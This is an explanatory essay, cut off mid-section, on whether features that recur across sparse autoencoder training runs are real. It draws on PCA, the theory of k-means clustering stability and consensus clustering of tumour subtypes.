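# Does agreement between training runs show that learned features are real?

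## The inference from agreement between runs to real features

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers in the field work with activation vectors, the lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a layer of the network produces for each piece of input, such as a fragment of a word. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore study directions in the space of activation vectors. They hypothesize that a network represents many concepts as directions, and that an activation vector is roughly the sum of the directions that apply to the input. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count this among its core hypotheses and add that nobody has rigorously proved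 it.

The usual tool for finding such directions without labelled examples is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. A learned feature is one direction in the dictionary, together with the rule for when it is active. Because training starts from random numbers, two runs on the same data can produce noticeably different dictionaries. A common response is to train the SAE several times and treat the features that recur across runs as real.

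### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $h$ be an activation vector with $d$ entries, and let the dictionary hold $n$ features, usually many more than $d$. The encoder turns $h$ into a code $z$ with one entry per feature:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc})$$

$W_{enc}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{enc}$ a vector of learned offsets, and $\sigma$ a function that removes negative values and leaves most entries at zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the code:

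$$\hat{h} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec} = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i\,a_i$$

The column $a_i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $z_i$ is how strongly the feature is active. For a sense of scale, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) used activation vectors of 512 numbers and dictionaries of 8,192 features in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*. In their sparsest setting, 64 features were active at a time.

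Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small. In the standard version the loss is

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the entries of $z$ and is weighted by $\lambda$. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but gradient descent can't use the count because its slope is zero almost everywhere. An SAE could lower the L1 penalty without making the code any sparser by shrinking every entry of $z$ and lengthening the columns of $W_{dec}$ to compensate. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers prevent this by holding every decoder column to length 1. The penalty still has a side effect called shrinkage, which is a reduction in the strength of features that are plainly present.

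TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty. The encoder keeps its $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so the main training objective is reconstruction error alone. Other variants learn a separate threshold for each feature. All of these methods reward reconstructing vectors from few features, and none of their objectives has a term for meaning or for what later layers of the network do with the activation.

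### What a seed changes, and how researchers compare runs

A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, which in most SAE studies are the starting weights and little else. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained their SAEs on exactly the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues did too, and concede that a shared order probably makes the runs easier to match. The loss is nonconvex, with many local optima, and different starting weights can lead training to different ones. In the largest model Paulo and Belrose tested, two runs shared only 30% of their features.

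Any such percentage depends on the rule used to match features. The features of a dictionary have no inherent order, and the SAE computes the same function if they are shuffled, so a comparison has to start by pairing them up. The measure of closeness is the decoder cosine, the cosine of the angle between two decoder columns, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

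One way to pair is with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, average the absolute cosines of the matched pairs into a single score for two dictionaries $A$ and $B$ of equal size:

$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(a_i,\, b_{\pi(i)})\right|$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all one-to-one pairings. PW stands for pairwise and MCC for mean correlation coefficient. The same formula gives GT-MCC when one dictionary is the ground truth, the set of directions used to build synthetic data.

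Best-match cosine is an alternative that takes less computation. It matches each feature to the closest feature in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same match. In practice this seems to make little difference. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules and got nearly identical sets of matched features, with an overlap (intersection divided by union) of 0.978.

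A PW-MCC of 0.8 is an average, so it could mean that every matched pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8, or that four fifths of the features match perfectly and the rest not at all. Researchers therefore also count the features whose similarity to their counterpart passes a threshold, usually 0.7. The counting rules differ, so two papers that both give a "percentage of shared features" may be counting different things. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared only if matching on encoder weights and matching on decoder weights give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on both. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports that strict count, the looser share of features with any counterpart above 0.7, and the mean best-match cosine similarity.

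The threshold is fairly loose. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which means that for two directions of length 1, 49% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so two of them would rarely be within 46 degrees of each other, but directions that far apart are still far from identical. Two features can also match a third without matching each other. If a feature in run 1 has a counterpart in run 2 and another in run 3, each 46 degrees away, those two counterparts can be at right angles to each other.

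With more than two runs, each feature can have a score of its own. Gerasimov and colleagues pick one run as the anchor and compute, for each of its features,

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a counterpart at cosine} \geq 0.7}{\text{number of other runs}}$$

This estimates the reappearance probability. Their main experiment used 96 SAEs, which gives 95 comparisons per feature. They call a feature stable if its estimate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The estimates are coarser with fewer seeds. Lim and colleagues mostly had three seeds and required a feature to have a match in both of the other two. A feature with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test about half the time.

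### The case for trusting what recurs

Song and colleagues state the inference most clearly in their position paper. They discuss SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders may see the dictionary but cannot check the data. They write that random initialisation can create features peculiar to one run, but a feature that keeps emerging is "more likely a stable abstraction learned from the data distribution" than an ephemeral artefact.

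The paper's other arguments are of a different kind. If each run gives a new dictionary, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular feature, and thousands of features have to be labelled again for every SAE. Methods that steer a model by a feature, or delete one to remove a bias, rely on the feature being well defined. Anyone who hopes to find a canonical set of features, complete and unique, also needs runs to agree first. These are good reasons to want agreement, but they would hold even if the recurring features were only a convenient coding scheme, because a label can carry over from run to run whether or not its feature corresponds to anything the network uses.

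Paulo and Belrose concluded from the low overlap they found that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations rather than a universal list of the features a model truly uses. Song and colleagues reply that even a pragmatic decomposition has more scientific value when its parts are demonstrably stable, and that the right architecture and training can make them much more stable than pessimists thought. They accept the objection that exploratory work can do without stability, but want claims about causes or safety to be backed by measured stability.

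A theorem that Song and colleagues adapt from earlier work on dictionary learning gives the position some support. Suppose every activation vector is an exact sum of at most $k$ dictionary directions, and two different codes with at most $k$ active features never produce the same vector. Then a rich enough set of examples admits only one dictionary, up to the order and scale of its columns. This property is called identifiability. Every run that meets the conditions and reaches zero error must find that dictionary, so all such runs agree. But the set of examples in the theorem has $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ members, which is more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active. The theorem also shows only that a unique answer leads to agreement. An auditor with two matching dictionaries wants to infer a unique answer from their agreement, which requires knowing what else could make the runs agree.

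Researchers currently use this inference. Lim and colleagues open with the problem of telling which features are "actually stable, rather than artifacts of initialization". They find that features in crowded parts of a dictionary recur most, and suggest as one explanation that those regions hold genuine, important concepts. Barez and colleagues are more cautious. They want every SAE study to report stability across seeds, but they score stability, causal validity and human interpretability separately. They also advise presenting SAE features as one of several valid approximate decompositions.

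### Four things "real" can mean

The inference is hard to assess partly because "feature" and "real" each have several meanings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions and circuit components among the things that researchers call features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points to a further ambiguity between the vehicle (the thing inside the network) and the content (what that thing represents). These ambiguities carry over to the claim that a feature is real, and "real" itself can mean at least four things.

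In the weakest sense of "real", a feature reflects structure in the distribution of activations. The activation vectors spread out or cluster along the feature's direction, and a fresh sample from the same network would show the same pattern. The phrase "learned from the data distribution" strictly implies only this weak sense.

A stronger claim is that the feature is one of the directions from which the data were built. This assumes that $h = D^{*}z^{*} + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D^{*}$ are the true features, $z^{*}$ indicates which of them are present, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Experimenters can check the claim in synthetic data because they chose $D^{*}$, but nobody chose it for a language model, and it may not exist. A feature can be real in the weak sense without meeting this stronger standard. For example, if two true features often occur together, the activations will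 vary a great deal along the direction midway between them, which is a fact about the distribution even though that direction is not a column of $D^{*}$.

A further claim is that the network computes with the feature, meaning that later layers use it and changing it changes the output. The standard test is ablation, which removes the feature's contribution and runs the rest of the network on what is left. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, a feature's activation must both predict a concept and be causally relevant to it. Matching features between runs cannot alone establish this causal role, as Lim and colleagues say of their own results.

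Last, "real" can mean that people recognise the concept, so that someone shown the inputs that activate the feature can say what they have in common. A feature can be real in the other senses without meeting this test, since a network may rely on units of information that have no natural human description. People are also good at finding a theme in any set of examples, so they may recognise a concept in a feature that isn't real in the other senses.

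We have no direct way to check whether a feature inside a trained network is real. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says it is not clear that any "ontic test" exists, meaning a test of whether the feature is there at all. It relies instead on an old argument from the philosophy of science, that a theory's success would be a miracle if the entities it describes did not exist. The inference from agreement between runs has the same form. It would be a strange coincidence for independent runs to learn the same feature if nothing were there, and the strength of the inference depends on how improbable that coincidence would be.

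### When recurrence is evidence

Take one of the four senses, and call a feature an artefact if it is not real in that sense. Bayes' rule then says how far a recurrence should move an auditor's opinion:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid\text{recurs})}{P(\text{artefact}\mid\text{recurs})} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{artefact})} \times \frac{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{real})}{P(\text{recurs}\mid\text{artefact})}$$

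The posterior odds that a recurring feature is real are the prior odds times a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a real feature recurs divided by the probability that an artefact does. Suppose the auditor starts at even odds. If real features recur with probability 0.8 and artefacts with probability 0.1, the ratio is 8 and the probability that a recurring feature is real rises from 50% to 89%. If artefacts also recur with probability 0.8, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 50%, even though the agreement rate is 80%.

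| Real features recur | Artefacts recur | Chance of being real, if it recurs | Chance of being real, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 89% | 18% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 67% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% | 75% |

In the last row, artefacts recur more readily than real features, so an auditor who keeps only recurring features would discard the ones more likely to be real. The probability that a recurring feature is real also depends on the prior. If only one learned feature in ten is real, a ratio of 8 raises that probability to 47%.

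A study of agreement between runs measures how often features recur overall, which blends the first two columns without giving either separately. The second column depends on where artefacts come from. Some come from the starting weights, and a new seed may not reproduce them, so evidence from agreement builds up quickly. If a real feature has a 0.8 chance of reappearing in a run and an artefact has a 0.1 chance, two reappearances in independent runs give a likelihood ratio of 64 and a 98% probability that the feature is real. But an artefact can also come from the loss function, the dictionary size or the choice of data, which all the runs share. A tenth seed is then about as likely to reproduce it as the second was. The contrast between a stable abstraction and an *ephemeral* artefact leaves out artefacts that persist across runs.

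### Principal component analysis, which always agrees with itself

Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older way of breaking data into directions, is the extreme case. The first principal component is the direction along which the data vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. PCA has no random start, so repeated runs on the same data return the same components, up to an arbitrary sign, unless there are exact ties in variance. Every component recurs with probability 1 whether or not it is real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from the agreement.

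Those components can mislead. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, show three datasets with identical principal components: a single bell-shaped cloud, a mixture of several bell-shaped clouds, and points that trace the outline of a dinosaur. The components capture all the structure only for the single cloud. Dyer and Kording also describe a result by the neuroscientist Maxwell Shinn, in which PCA on smooth signals yields wave-like components although nothing in the data oscillates.

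In *Estimating the construct validity of Principal Components Analysis*, Hope, Price and colleagues (2024) generated data from known hidden variables, ran PCA, and measured how often a component correlated significantly and selectively with one of those variables. Under the most favourable assumptions, a component nearly always did. Averaged over all their settings, the rate was 58% with two hidden variables and 20% with ten.

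Hope and colleagues then tried a harder test than reseeding, drawing a second, independent dataset from each source. Replication was a poor guide to validity. Whatever replication rate they required, fewer than 40% of the components that met it reached even a lenient standard of validity, and components that replicated every time did slightly worse than the others. These figures are averages over settings that the researchers chose, some of them implausible for any particular field, so the exact numbers would not carry over elsewhere. Their explanation is more general. PCA is deterministic, so two datasets with similar covariance (the pattern of which measurements rise and fall together) yield similar components, whether or not anything in the source corresponds to them.

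An SAE starts from random weights, so its runs can disagree. Agreement can therefore be more likely for a real feature than for an artefact, which would give a likelihood ratio above 1. The ratio has less room to exceed 1 as researchers fix more of the training run in advance, because each choice they fix can increase agreement among artefacts as well as real features.

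## K-means: stable results with the wrong number of clusters

K-means is a standard method for sorting data points into groups. It learns $K$ vectors and represents each data point by the nearest one. These vectors form a dictionary like an SAE's, except that exactly one feature is active at a time, always at strength 1. K-means also starts from random values, as an SAE does, and it is simple enough that mathematicians have proved a good deal about when its runs agree.

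### The algorithm and its instability

Given $n$ data points $X_1, \ldots, X_n$ and a number of clusters $K$, k-means looks for the $K$ centres that make the average squared distance from a point to its nearest centre as small as possible:

$$Q(c_1, \ldots, c_K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{k}\,\|X_i - c_k\|^2$$

The algorithm begins with $K$ starting centres, often data points picked at random. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Neither step can raise $Q$, but the algorithm may still stop at a local optimum, a solution better than those near it, instead of the global optimum, the best solution of all.

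Clusters have no inherent order, so a comparison of two runs has to pair them up first, as with dictionaries. The minimal matching distance is the share of points that change cluster under the most favourable pairing $\pi$:

$$d(C, C') = \min_{\pi}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{C(X_i) \neq \pi(C'(X_i))\}$$

In a survey of the theory, von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, defines instability as the expected distance between the clusterings of two independent samples $S_n$ and $S'_n$ from the same source:

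$$\text{Instab}(K, n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,d\big(C_K(S_n),\, C_K(S'_n)\big)\right]$$

The two samples contain different points, so to compare the clusterings, each one is first extended to the other sample's points. In k-means, this means assigning each of those points to the nearest centre. An instability of 0 means perfect agreement. This definition changes the data between runs, not the seed. The theory covers both kinds of change, which test different things.

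### Why stability came to decide the number of clusters

Researchers have to choose $K$, and they can't do it by minimising $Q$, because the lowest possible $Q$ keeps falling as centres are added and reaches zero with one centre per point. With labelled data, they could compare models by their predictions on held-out examples. Clustering has no labels to predict, so Lange, Braun and colleagues (2002) proposed a score based on stability in *Stability-Based Model Selection*. Part of the appeal is that researchers don't have to define what a cluster is.

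If the data form four groups of points at the corners of a square, only $K = 4$ gives the same answer every time. With $K = 2$, the algorithm can cut the square horizontally or vertically, and small variations in the sample determine which. With $K = 5$, it has to split one of the four groups, and it could be any of them. In practice, researchers perturb the dataset many times, usually by subsampling it or adding noise, and cluster each version. They then keep the $K$ with the lowest average distance between clusterings. Consensus clustering, a popular tool in cancer research, builds on the same idea.

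Some researchers now vary the seed instead of the data. *Rare Genomic Subtype Discovery from RNA-seq via Autoencoder Embeddings and Stability-Aware Clustering* (2025) looked for rare subtypes of kidney tumour by running k-means from 20 seeds for each $K$ between 2 and 10. One standard quality score was best at two clusters, but the researchers chose five because they were looking for small clusters that recurred.

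### A single best solution is enough for agreement

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál (2006), in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability*, studied an idealised k-means that always finds the global optimum. They proved that if the objective, computed on the whole source distribution, has a unique global optimum at some $K$, then instability at that $K$ goes to zero as the sample grows, whether or not $K$ is the right number of clusters.

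The proof is short. Let $C^{*}$ be the unique best clustering of the source. Uniqueness, in the sense the proof needs, means that any clustering with a score close enough to the best must itself be close to $C^{*}$, say within a distance $\eta$. In a large enough sample, the algorithm's clustering has such a score with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Its expected distance from $C^{*}$ is therefore at most $\eta + \delta$. Two clusterings can't be further from each other than the sum of their distances from $C^{*}$, so

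$$\text{Instab}(K, n) \leq 2(\eta + \delta)$$

and a larger sample makes both terms as small as one likes. The argument never needs $C^{*}$ to be a good description of the data. It needs only that nothing else scores as well.

If several clusterings tie for best, agreement can fail even with unlimited data. Ben-David and his co-authors proved this for ties that come from a symmetry. Every sample that leads the algorithm to one optimum then has an equally likely mirror image that leads it to another, so different samples keep producing different optima. They conjectured that any tie would have this effect. *Stability of K-Means Clustering* (Ben-David, Pál and Simon, 2007) settled the question for sources with finitely many possible values by showing that stability in this case depends solely on the number of optimal solutions.

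K-means runs can agree completely even when $K$ is wrong. Suppose a third of the data sit at 0, a third at 2 and a third at 10, and set $K = 2$. A run that starts with centres at 0 and 10, or at 2 and 10, groups 0 and 2 together at the first assignment and keeps them together. A run that starts with centres at 0 and 2 first forms the clusters {0} and {2, 10}, whose means are 0 and 6. The points at 2 are now closer to 0 than to 6, so they switch clusters, and this run also ends with {0, 2} and {10}. All three starting pairs give the same two clusters, although the data have three groups.

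If the middle mass moves from 2 to 5, the clusterings {0, 5}, {10} and {0}, {5, 10} have the same score, $Q = 25/6$. In any sample, the counts at 0 and 10 will differ slightly by chance, and the better clustering is the one that joins the middle mass to the smaller of the two. Two large samples therefore give different clusterings about half the time. When they do, a third of the points change cluster, so instability stays near 1/6 however much data there is. $K = 2$ is as wrong as it was before, and only the symmetry has changed.

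Results can be stable with too large a $K$ for the same reason. Ben-David and his co-authors consider data spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16, with $K = 3$. The third centre can split either interval, so k-means is unstable, as the intuition predicts. But if the right-hand interval holds slightly more than half of the data, splitting that interval becomes the only optimal solution, with centres at 2, 13 and 15. The idealised algorithm is then perfectly stable in the limit, even though it divides two groups into three clusters.

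For uniform data on the interval from 0 to 1, agreement is complete although there are no groups at all. With $K = 2$, let $b$ be the boundary between the clusters. The cluster means are $b/2$ and $(1+b)/2$, and the next boundary lies halfway between them:

$$b_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{b}{2} + \frac{1+b}{2}\right) = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{b}{2}$$

Each step halves the distance between $b$ and 1/2, so the boundary converges to 1/2 from any start. After ten steps, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains. Ben-David and his co-authors note that uniform data on an interval have a single best clustering for every $K$, which divides the interval into $K$ pieces of equal length. They expect real datasets to normally have a unique optimum too, since such datasets are rarely symmetric, and conclude that stability is the wrong tool for choosing the number of clusters.

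High agreement at every $K$ also occurs in practice. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (2025) clustered short texts and repeated each clustering 100 times with new seeds, and again with only 80% of the data or of the dimensions. Agreement gave no strong reason to reject any $K$. The paper still describes clusters that survive such changes as "more likely to represent genuine, consistent patterns in the data". That may well be true when they are compared with clusters that vanish on every rerun, but the clusters k-means finds in the uniform interval would survive the same changes.

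Ties can also escape notice if the runs share most of their data. Rakhlin and Caponnetto, in another paper called *Stability of k-Means Clustering*, showed that when several optima tie, runs go from agreeing to disagreeing when about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ points are new. In a sample of a million points from the masses at 0, 5 and 10, the counts at 0 and 10 typically differ by about 800, so replacing a few dozen points will seldom change which count is smaller.

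### Differences that shrink with the sample

Choosing $K$ by stability had often worked, which is puzzling if every $K$ with a unique optimum becomes perfectly stable. Shamir and Tishby (2007), in *Cluster Stability for Finite Samples*, argued that the explanation is how fast instability falls. Instability can approach zero for two values of $K$ and still be several times higher for one than for the other at every sample size.

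They proved a general version for k-means in *Model Selection and Stability in k-means Clustering* (2008), again assuming an algorithm that finds the global optimum and an optimum that is unique. Instability generally falls like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they multiplied the distance between two clusterings by $\sqrt{n}$. The result no longer vanishes as the sample grows, and its typical size depends on $K$. Von Luxburg gives the limiting average in this form:

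$$\text{RInstab}(K) = \sum_{i<j}\,\int_{B_{ij}} \frac{V_{ij}}{\|c_i - c_j\|}\; p(x)\,dx$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is the boundary between clusters $i$ and $j$, $p(x)$ is the density of the data there, and $V_{ij}$ describes how much the boundary fluctuates from sample to sample. Fluctuation reduces stability more where the data are dense, because more points are close enough to the boundary to switch clusters.

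For uniform data with $K = 2$, the rescaled instability is about 0.33. With 10,000 points, this means that about 33 points (0.33%) switch clusters from one sample to the next. If the middle half of the interval were empty, the boundary would still move a little, but it would stay inside the gap and no point would switch clusters. A careful enough measurement can therefore distinguish two real groups from an arbitrary cut, although both look almost perfectly stable.

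How reliably we can tell which of two values of $K$ is more stable depends on the ratio $R$ between their rescaled instabilities. Shamir and Tishby show that, in large samples and with $R$ above 3, a simple estimate from a single pair of clusterings ranks the two values wrongly with probability at most $(0.3 + 3\log R)/R$. A ratio of 100 gives a bound of 14%. They stress that the result is about finding the most stable $K$, which need not be good in any other sense.

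Shamir and Tishby simulated data from three well-separated bell curves on a line, with one further away from the other two, much like the masses at 0, 2 and 10. The most stable choice was $K = 2$. They think two is a reasonable answer here, since the data form a hierarchy with a coarse level and a fine one. But stability tends to favour the coarse level even when the researcher is interested in the fine one.

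Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008), in *Relating clustering stability to properties of cluster boundaries*, showed that instability is at most the amount of data in a thin tube around the boundaries of the best clustering, plus a small error term. So if k-means is very unstable despite having a unique optimum, many points must lie close to the boundaries, which suggests that a boundary cuts through a dense region.

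Drawing conclusions from agreement requires the converse, that stable clusterings have their boundaries in sparse regions, but this is false in general. Ben-David and von Luxburg constructed counterexamples in which the centres vary from sample to sample only in directions parallel to the boundary, so the boundary doesn't move even though it runs through dense data. Von Luxburg thinks these cases are artificial and that the converse usually holds in practice. If so, checking stability mainly detects too many clusters. An extra centre forces a boundary through a real group. If a centre is missing, two groups are joined and the remaining boundaries stay in the gaps.

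Shamir and Tishby proved that no sample size is large enough for every data source. For any sample size, there is a source for which the distance between clusterings shrinks to zero as the sample grows, but is still substantial at least a third of the time at that size or a larger one. Without further assumptions about the source, stability measured on a finite sample therefore does not guarantee what its value will be as the sample grows.

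### Jittering, jumping and what a new seed tests

The results on rescaling describe what von Luxburg calls jittering, in which the algorithm finds the same solution each time but its boundaries shift slightly, mainly because the sample has changed. None of these results involve seeds. Jumping, in which the algorithm ends in a different optimum, comes mainly from new starting centres, although new data can also cause it if several optima tie.

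Changing the seed on fixed data tests for jumping but provides almost no information about jittering, so it can't supply the evidence that Shamir and Tishby's defence of stability depends on. On a large uniform sample, a new seed would return the boundary to the same place, to within a few points, and the 33 points that move between samples of 10,000 would stay where they are.

On the other hand, reseeding can reveal disagreement that the theorem on unique optima leaves out, because real k-means gets stuck. Take the three equal masses again, with $K = 2$ and two different data values as starting centres:

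| Position of the middle mass | $Q$ if it joins 0 | $Q$ if it joins 10 | Where the three possible starts end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 10.67 | All three join it to 0 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 6.00 | Two join it to 0, one to 10 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 4.17 | One joins it to 0, one to 10, and one starts with a tie |

With the middle mass at 4, there is a unique global optimum and the idealised algorithm is perfectly stable in the limit, but the real algorithm ends in the worse clustering from one start in three. The real algorithm can stop at either clustering whenever the middle mass lies between 3⅓ and 6⅔, so runs with different seeds can disagree throughout that range, whereas the idealised algorithm has a tie only at exactly 5. For this reason von Luxburg regards the perfect stability of every $K$ as largely an artefact of the idealisation. However, runs of the real algorithm also agree when the middle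 mass is at 2 or the data are uniform, so the objection doesn't make stability a reliable test of $K$ in those cases.

### Two bell curves and a spare centre

Bubeck, Meilă and von Luxburg (2009) made the best theoretical case for reseeding in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. Their idea is that when clusters are well separated and each contains at least one starting centre, the centres tend to stay in the clusters where they began, so the result depends only on how many starting centres each cluster received. If $K$, the number of centres, equals the true number of clusters, each cluster gets one centre and every run ends in the same place. If $K$ is larger, the extra centres fall in different clusters on different runs, and the results differ.

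They proved a simple case, with unlimited data from two bell curves on a line. They mark out a region around the true means and check that one step of k-means can't move the centres out of it, so the centres never leave. In their example for $K = 2$, the means are 7 standard deviations apart and the smaller curve holds 20% of the data. If a run starts with one centre within 2.5 standard deviations of each mean, it also ends with one centre within that distance of each mean.

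For $K = 3$ they place the means 14.5 standard deviations apart and assume that the spare centre is equally likely to start near either one. There are then two mirror-image regions that the centres can't leave. Close to half of the runs end with the first curve split in two, and close to half with the second. Agreement between seeds therefore does distinguish the right $K$ from one that is too large by one, because of local optima that the idealised algorithm ignores.

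The proof assumes a starting rule that reliably puts a centre in every cluster. Picking data points at random often fails to do this. With $K$ clusters of equal size, the chance that $K$ random points fall in $K$ different clusters is $K!/K^K$, which is 50% for two clusters, 22% for three and 0.04% for ten. Bubeck and co-authors analysed a better rule, which draws more than $K$ candidate centres, runs one step of k-means, drops the candidates that have few points assigned to them, and picks from the rest so that the chosen centres are far apart.

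When the starting centres are random data points, runs can even agree more often with the wrong $K$ than with the correct one. Suppose the masses at 0, 2 and 10 are replaced by tight groups of equal size. With $K = 2$, every run still puts the groups at 0 and 2 together, so the runs always agree. With the correct $K = 3$, a run that starts with two or three centres in the group at 10 ends with one centre covering both 0 and 2, while the others divide the group at 10 between them. This happens with probability 7/27, or 26%, and all other starts find the three groups. Two runs with the correct $K$ therefore disagree at least 38% of the time.

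Simulations give reseeding better support than this example might suggest. Bubeck and co-authors drew samples of 100 points from mixtures of four or ten reasonably well-separated bell curves and ran k-means with $K$ from 2 to 10. They measured instability in three ways: with new seeds on fixed data, with new data from fixed starting centres, and with both changed at once. On the easiest mixture, all three methods identified the right number of clusters. On two harder mixtures, with groups of unequal size or in ten dimensions, new data alone did not identify it, but instability had a clear minimum around the right number in both methods that used new seeds.

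Contrary to their theory, restarting k-means 50 times and keeping the best result made little difference. They had expected this to hide the local optima and make wrong values of $K$ look more stable. Since every dataset consisted of separate groups, the simulations are evidence that agreement between seeds can help to count groups that exist, but they don't test whether agreement shows that there are any groups.

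### Where the guarantees stop

There is no firm result for a $K$ that is too small. Some clusters then have no starting centre, centres move between clusters, and whether the runs agree depends on small details of the data. Von Luxburg illustrates this with three bell curves in a plane, two at the top, 10 units apart, and one at the lower left, 14 units below the upper left one. With $K = 2$ and curves of equal weight, k-means nearly always merges the top two. If the upper right curve holds 60% of the data and the others 20% each, k-means sometimes merges the top two and sometimes the left two.

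Merging two groups with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ at a distance $D$ adds $D^2 w_1 w_2/(w_1 + w_2)$ to the objective. With equal weights, merging the top two adds 16.7 and merging the left two adds 32.7. With the unequal weights, these merges add 15 and 19.6, which are close enough that the starting centres determine which pair is merged. $K = 2$ is wrong by the same amount in both cases, so an auditor can learn about the groups' distances and weights from the agreement in the first case, but not how many groups there are.

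The positive results also require compact, roughly round clusters, which a single centre can represent. K-means can only cover a long or curved cluster by cutting it into several round pieces. Von Luxburg accepts that stability can't find the true number of clusters in such data, but adds that it makes little difference whether a cluster is cut into five pieces or seven.

The more severe limit, according to von Luxburg, is that the number of clusters must be on the order of ten rather than a hundred. With many clusters, the boundary that wrongly splits one of them is such a small part of the total boundary that other sources of instability can hide its effect. The rules for choosing starting centres are also more likely to leave a cluster without one. The same problems arise if the data have few clusters but the user sets $K$ very high. SAE dictionaries have thousands of features, far outside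 the range for which anyone has shown that agreement identifies the right number of clusters.

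## Tumour subtypes: stable groups found in data without groups

Cancer researchers cluster tumours by gene activity, hoping to find subtypes that need different treatment. They usually look for fewer than ten clusters, within the range where agreement between runs has some theoretical support. But researchers using the field's standard method can find stable clusters even in data that have no groups.

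### Consensus clustering and its heat map

Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, developed the method for datasets that list the activity of about a thousand genes in each tissue sample. For a chosen number of clusters $K$, they draw 80% of the samples at random, sort them into $K$ clusters and note which pairs end up together. They typically do this 500 times. The consensus index of samples $i$ and $j$ is

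$$M(i,j) = \frac{\text{number of runs that put } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster}}{\text{number of runs that drew both } i \text{ and } j}$$

Each pair of samples appears together in about 64% of the draws, so each index is based on roughly 320 runs. An index of 1 means the two samples always shared a cluster, and 0 means they never did. Researchers can build the same table from runs that differ only in their random start.

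Monti and colleagues colour the table from white (0) to dark red (1) and place samples with high indices next to each other. Perfect agreement appears as solid red squares on a white background, one per cluster. They make a heat map for each $K$ and look for the cleanest one. They also calculate how much the area under the cumulative distribution of the indices grows from one $K$ to the next, and stop where the growth levels off. They concede that this calculation can't choose between one cluster and two, so the researcher has to judge from the shape of the curves whether there are any clusters.

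The method assumes that the more consistently clusters survive resampling, "the more we can be confident that these clusters represent real structure". Monti and colleagues tested it on two simulated datasets without clusters, each with 60 samples and 600 genes, and correctly concluded that $K = 1$. Their tests on real tissue were easier than a search for unknown subtypes, because the researchers kept only the genes that best separated the known classes.

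Other researchers came to treat the heat map as evidence that subtypes exist. In *ConsensusClusterPlus (Tutorial)*, a guide to software for the method, Wilkerson (2023) says that the method provides "quantitative evidence" for the number and membership of clusters. *Integrated genomic analysis identifies clinically relevant subtypes of renal clear cell carcinoma* reports three "robust" clusters of kidney tumours because stability improved up to $K = 3$ and no further. It also reports that patients in one cluster had clearly worse survival, which is separate evidence that the clusters matter.

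Some studies have no such support. *Immunoproteomic insights into inflammatory diseases of the critically endangered black rhinoceros* sorted 80 blood samples into two stable clusters and describes them as capturing "biologically meaningful variation". The clusters were not significantly associated with subspecies, sex, age class or reported health. They could still reflect something nobody recorded, but the main evidence for that is their stability.

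### Stable clusters in a circle and a square

Şenbabaoğlu, Michailidis and Li (2014) tested consensus clustering in *Critical limitations of consensus clustering in class discovery*. Their motivating example was glioblastoma, a brain cancer that The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large tumour-profiling project, had divided into four subtypes by this method. The subtypes are called Proneural, Neural, Classical and Mesenchymal, and each has its own marker genes (*SWIM tool application to expression data of glioblastoma stem-like cell lines*). The consensus heat map showed four crisp blocks. But the blocks were much fainter in a plain table of correlations between tumours, and the first three principal components showed no visible gaps between the subtypes.

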